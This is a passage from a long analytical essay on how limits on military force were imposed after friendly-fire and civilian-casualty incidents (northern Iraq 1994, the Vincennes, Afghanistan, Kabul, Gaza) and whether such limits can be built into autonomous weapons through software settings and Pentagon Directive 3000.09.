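The visual pass was the decisive check. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and told GAO that the look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". The wingman looked for two or three seconds from further away. The accident board said neither pilot could have been expected to see the helicopters' markings at that speed and distance. The Army had given the Air Force training photographs of its helicopters, but they were taken from the ground and none of the Black Hawks in them had the extra tanks.

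The IFF evidence that the helicopters were friendly was stronger than the pilots believed. The encrypted mode gave a friendly reply for about a second, which the lead pilot later put down to a glitch. The AWACS was also receiving friendly replies from the helicopters for several minutes before the shot. The president of the accident board said one of the simpler modes gave no reply because the wrong code was used. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis that found the pilots should have seen a reply with the settings they described, whatever the code, and nobody has explained why they did not.

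The pilots interpreted each ambiguous result believing, wrongly, that no friendly helicopter was in the zone. In fact, a helicopter there was more likely to be friendly than Iraqi. American helicopters flew there routinely, while Eflein notes that no Iraqi helicopter had entered the northern zone since the ban began, and that the last Iraqi intrusion of any kind had been by a jet 15 months earlier. A pilot who knew this would have wanted very strong evidence before calling a helicopter Iraqi, but the schedule had led these pilots to rule out friendly ones.

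The duty to report failed for other reasons. About a week before 14 April, another pair of F-15 pilots had at first ignored the officer serving as Airborne Command Element, who had ordered them to break off an intercept. The director of air operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer's word was final and that pilots must follow the control order. This was in effect a limit imposed after an incident, and it failed on 14 April, when the pilots talked to a controller but never reported to the officer. The officer overheard them but did not intervene, and later testified to having had no idea that they would act so quickly.

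The pilots had no need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The operation's commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots had made them rush. Two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later, and F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous shootdown. GAO could not say whether a report would have saved the helicopters, because the officer receiving it would have had to learn of their presence from the AWACS crew, who had lost track of them.

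### What the command changed

Commanders began changing procedures within a day. They restricted how pilots could engage helicopters but left them more freedom against jets. Defense Secretary William Perry explained that pilots have more time to check a helicopter because it flies much more slowly. This limit had very little downside. The wingman testified that a Hind would have been no threat to an F-15, and a real one could not have gone far while the pilots checked.

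Perry's reasoning had precedents. Eflein points out that pilots over Bosnia already had separate rules for helicopters and jets, and needed radio permission from a headquarters in Italy before firing. Over southern Iraq, fighters needed clearance from an AWACS before engaging a jet. The commander in northern Iraq had the authority to impose similar rules and, according to one witness, used to tell fellow pilots that they never needed to shoot at a helicopter. That advice became a rule only after 26 people had died.

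Most of the other changes gave pilots better information without restricting them. The command put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. It also required every aircraft to pass a check of its encrypted IFF before entering the zone. If pilots know where their own helicopters are, they are less likely to mistake one for an enemy, and they can still fire at an actual enemy.

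It is hard to tell how much any of this achieved. Under the old rules, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, so a similar record under the new rules would prove little. Reviewers who inspected the operation in October 1995, a year and a half after the shootdown, recommended 166 further improvements.

### How practice drifts from the rules

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the shootdown to "practical drift". His publisher, Princeton University Press, defines this as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

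*Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the safety magazine ISHN, describes how units gradually stop following safety rules. Planners write strict rules for a worst case in which every unit depends on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and the rules seem to get in the way. People skip the steps that look pointless, nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn the shortcuts as the normal way to work. Each unit still assumes that the others are following the original rules. Eventually, on an unusual day, the units do depend on one another, and that assumption proves false.

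Much of what happened in northern Iraq fits this. The helicopters usually stayed near the Turkish border, so AWACS crews had stopped handing them over to the controller for the no-fly zone. The helicopter pilots stayed on the border frequency and kept using the identification code for Turkey. The command had also exempted them from the rule that fighters must sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but had not told the fighter pilots. All of these arrangements mattered on 14 April, when the helicopters flew much deeper into Iraq than usual.

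After a disaster, managers usually tighten the rules, but Snook warned that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift". If he is right, people start to drift from a strict limit imposed after an accident once the memory of it fades and the extra steps seem pointless again.

The evidence for practical drift is thin. Snook developed the theory from one accident, and *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) noted a lack of empirical research on it. The theory also does not explain everything that went wrong in 1994. Leveson and colleagues agree that practice had adapted over time, but they found that nobody had ever written procedures for AWACS crews to handle helicopters in the zone, so the crews had no rule to drift from. The pilots who, a week earlier, had ignored an order to break off were defying a rule they knew. Commanders can look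 for drift by watching daily work, but they need to write procedures where none exist and discipline people who defy orders.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

In the Persian Gulf, by contrast, US forces came under pressure to fire sooner. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark. The ship did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. The two incidents could be read as cause and effect, with the Navy loosening its rules because the Stark had waited too long and the Vincennes then firing too soon.

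A 1989 article from the U.S. Naval Institute says that commanders in the Gulf received revised rules as a direct result of the attack on the Stark. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also describes this revision. But both say the new rules "clarified" a captain's authority to act against hostile intent, which suggests that the authority already existed.

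The Navy's inquiry into the Stark had also found that the rules in force were "sufficient to enable Stark to defend herself" without taking the first hit. A 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains why the captain might not have used them: "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Iraqi jets had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and had hit 40 ships. The regional command was more worried about mines and political incidents than about an air attack on an American ship. The jet that attacked the Stark was on a familiar flight path, so its approach did not look like an attack until it was too late.

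The main change after the Stark was therefore in what the Navy expected of its captains. The Navy forced out the Stark's captain. In April 1988, about ten weeks before the Vincennes fired, Stars and Stripes (1988) quoted an unnamed admiral who considered reluctance to shoot a greater problem than a trigger-happy commander.

The rules did loosen that month, but for a different reason. After a one-day battle with Iran, President Reagan allowed US warships to defend neutral merchant ships under attack nearby. Captains previously had to ignore such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, calls the change an even more aggressive expansion of the rules. It gave American ships more reason to confront Iranian gunboats, and the Vincennes was fighting gunboats when the airliner took off. But the captain defended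 firing on the airliner as self-defence, which the rules had also allowed in 1987.

The Vincennes crew's mistakes about the aircraft explain more. The crew reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the ship's recorders did not show that code. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said publicly that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The US frigate Sides, which was watching the same aircraft, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Both crews could act against hostile intent, but only the Vincennes crew believed it had seen any.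 The comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes was in a gun battle and the Sides was not.

The Vincennes's captain also seems to have treated an unknown aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. Crowe told reporters that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out that the aircraft had come to join the fight. A confirmed-target rule requires evidence before firing, but the captain was looking for evidence before holding fire, and he had about seven minutes to find it. The Pentagon treated the aircraft's failure to answer 12 broadcast warnings as important, although silence from a civilian airliner is weak evidence that it is a fighter.

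The Pentagon acknowledged crucial errors aboard the Vincennes but cleared its captain and crew and put most of the blame on Iran. In just over a year, the Navy had ended the career of the Stark's captain, who held fire, and excused the Vincennes's captain, who killed 290 civilians. Other captains could reasonably conclude that it was safer for them to shoot. That lesson may have mattered more than the wording of the rules, but the record does not show whether the Vincennes would have held fire if the Stark had never been hit.

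### The air strike directive in Afghanistan

NATO commanders in Afghanistan tried for several years to reduce civilian deaths, and issued orders on restraint in 2007 and 2008. In May 2009, American air strikes on the village of Granai killed dozens of civilians. General Stanley McChrystal took command of international forces the following month and issued a new tactical directive in July.

In the directive, McChrystal told leaders at every level to scrutinise and limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. He wanted troops to break off a fight near houses if they could do so safely, because letting an insurgent escape would harm the campaign less than bombing a family. The directive made an exception for self-defence when troops had no other way to counter a threat.

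Civilian deaths caused by the Afghan government and its foreign allies then fell, according to the annual reports of the UN mission in Afghanistan. American losses rose, according to the independent count by iCasualties.

| Year | Civilians killed by government and international forces | Of these, killed in air strikes | American troops killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | about 155 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | about 315 |
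| 2010 | 440 | 171 | about 500 |

From 2008 to 2010, civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69 per cent, while other civilian deaths caused by these forces hardly changed, going from 276 to 269. The fall was therefore concentrated in the kind of attack the directive was aimed at. US Air Force figures show that aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in 2008 and slightly more in 2010, when there was also much more fighting, but the number of civilians killed per 100 weapons fell from about 11 to about 3.

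This is good evidence that forces became more careful, but the directive may not be the only cause. Earlier orders had already called for more care. By 2010, commanders also had more surveillance aircraft and more ground troops who could see a target themselves. Total civilian deaths kept rising because insurgents killed many more people each year.

### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Many soldiers complained that headquarters refused or delayed air and artillery support while they were under fire, and that insurgents had learned to shoot from houses. The complaint became closely associated with the village of Ganjgal, where insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops in September 2009. A command post turned down repeated requests for artillery, and five Americans died in the ambush or later from their wounds. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command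 post.

Ganjgal does not show whether the directive was at fault. The directive's self-defence exception should have covered troops in an ambush, but officers who know that civilian deaths could end their careers may refuse even a shot that the rules allow. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval, which suggests he thought some had been doing so.

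The rise in American deaths is weaker evidence for the complaint than it looks. American troop numbers roughly tripled over the same period, and many of the new troops went to the most violent provinces. Roadside bombs caused more than half of the coalition's combat deaths in 2009 and 2010, and air strikes on houses would have prevented few of those deaths.

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), written for the US military by Sarah Sewall, then at Harvard, and Larry Lewis, a military analyst, compared the military's records of civilian harm and of its own losses. It found that forces had reduced civilian casualties without an apparent increase in risk to themselves or loss of effectiveness. It also found that troops often harmed civilians because they had misidentified them. Better identification can reduce such harm without making troops hold fire against a real enemy. The full study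 is classified, so outsiders cannot check how it separated the directive's effects from those of other changes in those years. An average across the whole force could also hide harm to the few patrols that needed air support and did not get it.

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter, Iyengar and colleagues (2010) studied how violence changed after international forces harmed civilians. They combined the coalition's records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties over 15 months with its records of attacks, district by district. Heavy fighting produces both civilian casualties and further attacks, so they matched districts that had similar earlier trends in violence. In an average-sized district, a typical incident with two civilian casualties led to about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks.

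Matching makes the result more credible, but it cannot rule out every hidden difference between districts, such as a planned offensive. The researchers also measured the effect of civilian casualties, not of the directive. But if both effects are real, restraint protected some troops by making later attacks less common. This would help explain why soldiers and analysts disagreed, since a patrol that did not get its air strike knew exactly what it had lost through restraint, while troops who avoided an attack a month later never knew that they had benefited.

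The directive did not stop every strike it was meant to prevent. In September 2009, two months after McChrystal issued it, a German colonel near Kunduz called in American jets against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. He obtained the jets by falsely reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, which brought the strike within the directive's exception for troops in danger. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd around the tankers as a warning, but the colonel declined. The bombs killed scores of people, many of them civilians.

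### The American reforms after Kabul

The United States later tried to make civilian protection depend less on who commanded a particular war. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The strike team had followed his car for about eight hours and mistaken ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. An Air Force investigation attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

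In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan for all the armed forces to reduce civilian harm. It paid for specialist staff at the major commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, better investigations, and procedures to make someone challenge an identification before a strike. Those procedures were a direct response to Kabul, where a team had hours to check its first impression but kept finding support for it. The plan placed few direct restrictions on who could fire. In December 2023 the department turned much of it into a standing instruction.

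The reforms hardly had time to produce results. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon, now under Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the centre and the office that directed the work. Congress had written the centre into law in 2022, so the department could remove its staff more easily than abolish it. By the time the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, the reforms were probably still required by law, but with little working organisation left to carry them out.

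### The Israeli changes after the World Central Kitchen strike

On 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew in Gaza hit three cars of the aid organisation World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The organisation had cleared the convoy's route with the Israeli army. The army's inquiry found that the details had not reached the people directing the drone. They thought they had seen a gunman get into one of the cars, and the object they took for a gun was probably a bag. The cars had the organisation's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it at night.

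The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more. It said the strikes had violated its procedures, so a tighter rule would not necessarily have prevented them. Some of its changes therefore dealt with information. It planned markings visible to thermal cameras and set up a closer link between aid organisations and the regional command. Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed forces who reviewed the case because one of the dead was Australian, also concluded that existing controls had failed.

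Attacks on aid workers continued after the army's 2024 changes. In March 2025, Israeli ground troops near Rafah killed 15 medics and rescue workers, some of them in marked ambulances. The army's inquiry again found misidentification and breaches of orders, and the army dismissed a deputy commander. The attack did not directly test the 2024 changes, which had mainly improved how drone crews recognised aid convoys. But it shows how narrow a limit adopted after an incident can be, because ground troops made the same type of error with ambulances.

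### When limits held and when they eroded

Limits on force had few drawbacks when there was time to wait, but people did not always use them. The F-15 pilots could have taken another pass, and the team in Kabul had most of a day. In both cases, the people who wanted to fire also decided whether they had checked enough. Over Bosnia, pilots had to ask a headquarters for permission, so they could not fire sooner just because they felt sure.

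Limits also lasted better when commanders could see whether people were following them. The commander in northern Iraq thought everyone was following the limits. He flew with an F-16 squadron whose briefings included the helicopters' flights, and he assumed the F-15 pilots received the same information. But the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules because its pilots sometimes flew low. The commander had asked for an F-15 pilot on his staff but did not have one. In Afghanistan, a special cell recorded reports of civilian casualties, so commanders could notice when a restriction was failing before the next disaster.

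The self-defence exception was a harder problem. The colonel at Kunduz used it to obtain a strike on people who were threatening nobody, while officers at Ganjgal failed to use it for troops who were under attack. A tighter exception would have made the error at Kunduz harder to make but the one at Ganjgal more likely. Better information about who was in danger would have helped in both cases.

Most of these limits depended heavily on the support of whoever was in charge. McChrystal's directive kept most of its force under Petraeus because Petraeus also believed in it. The American reforms had a budget, a staff and a law behind them, but a new defence secretary could still start to dismantle them within weeks of taking office.

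## The view that limits can be built into autonomous systems

Some roboticists and defence officials think that limits adopted after such incidents could work better on machines than they have on people. The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq had orders to report an intercept but fired without doing so. If engineers had made the report a condition in a weapon's software, the weapon could not have fired until the report had been sent.

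Software applies a rule every time it runs, even after long quiet periods, so it does not gradually depart from written procedure as human units can. It also does not tire or fear for its life. Commanders can accept the loss of a drone, so they can order it to hold fire even when it is about to be destroyed, which they could hardly order a crew to do. Limits on drones therefore need less of an exception for self-defence than limits on human units, but they still need some, because a drone that guards a base is protecting people.

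A command can also change a whole fleet with one update, instead of relying on briefings to reach every unit. The software can log what the sensors detected, which settings were in force and which conditions the target met. Engineers can then test a proposed limit on recorded data, whereas a commander who restricts pilots has to guess at the effects. They can run the data from an incident through the weapon again to see whether it would have held fire at the friendly vehicle, and replay earlier engagements to count the real threats that the limit would have let through.

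Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, adds that people set a low standard for machines to meet. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted. People made most of those misidentifications. Work expects artificial intelligence to reduce such errors, especially in air defence, and suggests that better data processing might have prevented the Vincennes from shooting down the Iranian airliner. The Afghan figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that a machine would have done better with the same targets.

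### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known early version of this idea in work for the US Army. Arkin described it in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin expected robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. One reason to think this possible was an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them or damaging their property needlessly.

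Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that would breach one. It also checks a list of obligations, which are the targets the robot has been ordered to attack. If no obligation applies, the robot holds fire, even if the attack would breach no prohibition.

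For an attack that passes both checks, the software estimates the harm to civilians and searches for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least. If even the least harmful option would do more harm than the target's military value justifies, the governor blocks the attack.

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real incident in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was a protected site. The simulation supplied the fighters' identity and the site's status, so it tested whether the software applied the rule correctly, not whether a drone could have recognised the fighters or the protected site.

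Another part of Arkin's design, the "ethical adaptor", is a kind of post-incident limit. After each attack, it compares the harm done with the harm the software predicted and adds any excess to a running total that Arkin called guilt. When the total passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, one class after another, for the rest of the mission. This could restrict a robot within seconds of a mistake, before any inquiry. But the total rises only if the robot's sensors or a person registers the mistake, so a drone that destroys a friendly truck and logs it as an enemy truck keeps the use of all its weapons.

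### Limits as settings

Designers have limited real weapons with simpler methods than Arkin's. According to Work, American autonomous weapons have compared what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and attacked only what matched. Designers also restricted where and how long the weapons could search. The CAPTOR mine of 1979, for example, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep sea floor. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines stayed away because their crews knew where the mines were.

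Seven settings are enough to express most of the post-incident limits that commanders place on people.

| Setting | What it fixes | Post-incident limit it can express |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted target profiles | Which kinds of object the weapon may attack | Confirmed-target rule, or a limit on target type |
| Confidence threshold | How well an object must match a profile | Confirmed-target rule |
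| Area boundary | Where the weapon may attack | Limit of place |
| Time limit | How long it may attack after activation | Limit of time |
| Cap on engagements | How many attacks it may make before it stops | Halt, if the cap is zero |
| Required approval | Whether it waits for a person, and at what level of command | Ban on automatic mode, or a higher-authority rule |
| Default on loss of contact | What it does when it cannot reach that person | Keeps an approval rule in force when the link fails |

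Rules for human soldiers rarely include anything like a cap on engagements. With a cap of one, a drone stops after its first attack until somebody has looked at the result. This limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it also makes the drone useless against the second vehicle in a column.

The Pentagon has already decided once that settings like these were not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, to hunt missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and the enemy could have jammed it. Work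 cites the decision as evidence that the US military will give up a weapon it considers too risky. The decision also shows the weakness of confining a weapon to a set area, since people who are not targets may be inside it.

### One order, rewritten for a drone

Suppose that armed drones circle a base and attack pickup trucks with mounted guns. One of them destroys an allied engineers' truck because the drilling rig on the back looks like a gun. The software had given the truck a match of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.85. The commander then issues an order:

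*Drones will engage only confirmed gun trucks that show hostile intent, within three kilometres of the base and never on the supply road. The operations centre will approve every engagement, unless immediate fire is necessary to protect the base. This order lasts 72 hours.*

A staff officer has to turn this into settings.

| Words in the order | Setting | What the officer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
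| "Gun trucks" | Delete every other target profile | Whether to keep a profile that a drilling rig can match |
| "Confirmed" | Raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 | The number, which the order does not give |
| "Within three kilometres", "never on the supply road" | Draw a circle, and close a strip along the road | How wide the strip should be |
| "The operations centre will approve every engagement" | Require approval from that centre | What happens if the link fails |
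| "72 hours" | Set a time limit | Whether the drones then stop or return to the old settings |
| "Hostile intent" | None | |
| "Unless immediate fire is necessary" | None | |

The words about place can be translated into software almost perfectly. "Confirmed" can be translated into a number, but someone has to choose that number first. A threshold of 0.95 would have prevented the attack on the engineers, but it would not prevent the next one if the software gave another drilling rig 0.97. The number measures how closely an object resembles the profile, which is not necessarily the probability that the object is an enemy.

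The officer also has to fill gaps in the order that a human crew would have noticed and asked about. If the time limit expires and nothing replaces it, the drones return to the settings under which they killed allied engineers. The order also doesn't mention a cap on engagements. One attack per drone would be a sensible cap until someone knows how many other friendly vehicles look like gun trucks.

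The officer cannot enter "hostile intent" as a setting because it refers to what a driver means to do. The officer can replace it with something a sensor can measure, such as a truck approaching the gate at more than 60 kilometres an hour without slowing at the warning lights. An ally rushing a wounded soldier to the base would meet that test, and an attacker who drove slowly would not. The new rule may still be a good one, but it differs from the commander's, and the commander ought to see it before the drones fly.

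The exception "unless immediate fire is necessary" is harder still, because someone must weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of misidentifying a particular truck. The officer could define necessity as a gun truck already firing from within 500 metres, which is measurable but lets the attacker shoot first. Without the exception, the base would lose the use of its drones whenever the link was jammed. The remaining option is to let a named person switch off the approval requirement during an attack, which reintroduces human judgement and its faults.

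People who favour built-in limits can reply that vague wording caused much of the trouble with limits on humans. A measurable condition would be harder to stretch than the self-defence exception that the German colonel used at Kunduz, provided that the weapon checks the condition with its own sensors instead of relying on what somebody types in.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which contains the American definition of an autonomous weapon, also sets out how designers and commanders should limit one. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes that the January 2023 version was the first major update since 2012. Lawfare points out that the directive bans no weapons and only determines which ones need an extra review. People inside and outside the Pentagon have often believed that it bans certain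 weapons.

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The directive gives no figures, so a boundary of three kilometres or 300 could comply. The weapon must also show its status clearly, show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will carry out, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. By Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 did not understand what the system would do next.

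The directive also covers changes to a weapon after its initial operational tests. Testers must check that these changes have not degraded critical safety features, and each new operating state needs its own tests. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, testers may have to retest the whole weapon. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior approval, its reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

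Three senior officials conduct that review before formal development and again before fielding. They must repeat it if changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon outside what they approved. Limits are therefore easier to tighten than to loosen, because a smaller area or a shorter list of targets will normally stay within the earlier approval, while a new type of target may not.

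The directive exempts many defensive weapons from the senior review. To qualify, a weapon must be supervised by an operator, defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select equipment, not people, as targets. A Patriot in automatic mode qualifies, and the drones in the example might too. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when a military need is urgent. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a section of US defence legislation on notifying such waivers.

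In 2019, seven years after the review was introduced, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did.

The president ordered another revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and notes that it puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan argued that the definitions needed tightening but not an overhaul. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the requirements described here are those of the 2023 text.

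### A minimum of five seconds

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how long that judgment should take. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement.

Under the proposal, a commander could waive the delay when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI wants operator approval to be the norm, and wants anyone who removes the operator from the decision to justify doing so.

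ARI chose five seconds from research on how quickly people take in a situation. It argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is going on in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds and then levels off. Part of the evidence is a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter on drivers of automated cars, in which people watched short clips of traffic and then reconstructed the scene. Their placement of the cars stopped improving much after seven to twelve seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed is one of the main clues for telling a missile from an aircraft, so five seconds may be too short to make that distinction, the most important judgement in air defence.

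In its account of the Patriot, ARI says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it, yet it proposes a minimum of five seconds. ARI describes that as the lower bound of what is useful and says that operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

The exclusion for urgent defence would probably have covered both Patriot shootdowns, since the crews thought they were facing missiles. The delay would therefore mostly apply to weapons that seek out vehicles, buildings or people, which is sensible because a few seconds seldom matter as much against those targets. The law would need to require the weapon to wait for approval, as ARI intends. If it required only a five-second window, a weapon that fired without approval when the window closed would still comply.

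ARI also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, the gaps in that data, its known failures, and the uses it should not be fielded for. The staff officer at the base could then look up whether anyone had tested the drones on trucks with drilling rigs.

### The same mistake in every weapon

An update that corrects a whole fleet at once can also put the same error into all of it, as Scharre argued in the 2016 report on operational risk. People err in different ways, so a second crew in the same position may well act differently, as Alpha Battery did when it held its fire on the other F/A-18. Machines with the same hardware and software will repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions arise, until somebody intervenes.

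Suppose 40 crews receive a new order and each has a one in ten chance of misreading it. On average four crews get it wrong, and more than ten almost never do. Now suppose an officer enters the order as a setting for 40 drones, with the same one in ten chance of an error. The average is still four drones with the wrong rule, but the actual number is either none or all 40. A commander who can accept four confused crews might not accept a one in ten chance that the entire fleet attacks friendly trucks.

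Shared settings also help the enemy, because an attacker who discovers that one drone never fires on the supply road then knows that none of them do.

Engineers can reduce the risk of an error shared by the whole fleet. They can load the new settings on to four of 40 drones, watch those for a day and then update the rest, although the other 36 must meanwhile stay on the ground or fly with the settings that caused the accident. They can have a second officer check each entry. They can cap attacks across the fleet as well as for each drone. With a cap of one attack per drone, a bad setting could still produce 40 mistaken attacks, while a shared cap of two would stop the fleet after the second. A shared cap only works while the drones can communicate, and an enemy could use it up with two decoys.

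An error shared by the whole fleet is also easier to correct once somebody has found it. Investigators can find the wrong setting in the log and correct it in every drone with one more update, whereas a commander with four confused crews must first identify them. This advantage depends on how fast the fleet fires compared with how fast people notice the error. If the drones attack once a week, the error may well be corrected before the next attack. In a mass attack, all 40 could fire before anybody has looked at the first wreck.

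### Testing the new settings

A change meant to prevent one accident can interact badly with another setting, as the Patriot standby order seems to have done in 2003. Critics therefore doubt that a command can safely alter an autonomous weapon overnight, even if the update can be sent that quickly.

Proponents usually reply that most limits need no new software. If testers have tried the drones with boundaries from one to ten kilometres and thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99, a commander who picks three kilometres and 0.95 is using them as tested. But new code, such as a rule for recognising drilling rigs, needs fresh tests.

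This answer works well for one setting at a time but less well for combinations. Seven settings with five possible values each give 78,125 combinations, far more than anyone can test in flight. Testers can run many of them in simulation, which the directive tells them to do whenever feasible, but a simulation includes only the faults and conditions its builders thought of. A command could instead approve a few complete packages in advance, say for a quiet day, a mass attack and the day after a friendly-fire incident. Commanders would lose some flexibility, but testers could check each package thoroughly before anyone needed it.

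Some recent Pentagon rules aim to shorten reviews. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also allowed interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance, apparently the same memo, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

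The material-change test suits limits imposed after an incident fairly well, since tightening a limit seldom creates a new danger. But someone has to decide which changes are material. In 2003 an officer could reasonably have judged that putting the launchers on standby only made the batteries safer.

The Pentagon has been stricter about software that AI writes. Under a policy that took effect on 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers remain accountable for the code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An AI tool could draft a correction to such a function within minutes of an accident, but a person would have to approve it before the drones could use it.

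Testing beforehand will not find every bad combination, so the command also has to watch how the weapon behaves under the new settings. It may not always do so. In an October 2026 review, GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. But the office that teaches project teams about those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

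## The view that a person must confirm every target

In August 2009 a platoon of US Army Rangers was climbing a ridge in eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight that would last 27. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the platoon and closing in. Its snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. The platoon leader, Ray Ramos, authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos argues from this mistake that a person should keep the decision to fire in close ground combat.

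Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But Ramos would let software only inform the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge". The staff officer in the drone example found no setting for "hostile intent" or "unless immediate fire is necessary". People who want a person to confirm every target regard such phrases as the most important part of the order. In their view, a commander who limits force is instructing someone who can judge, and a machine can follow the instruction only if a person decides on each attack.

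### The person was wrong too

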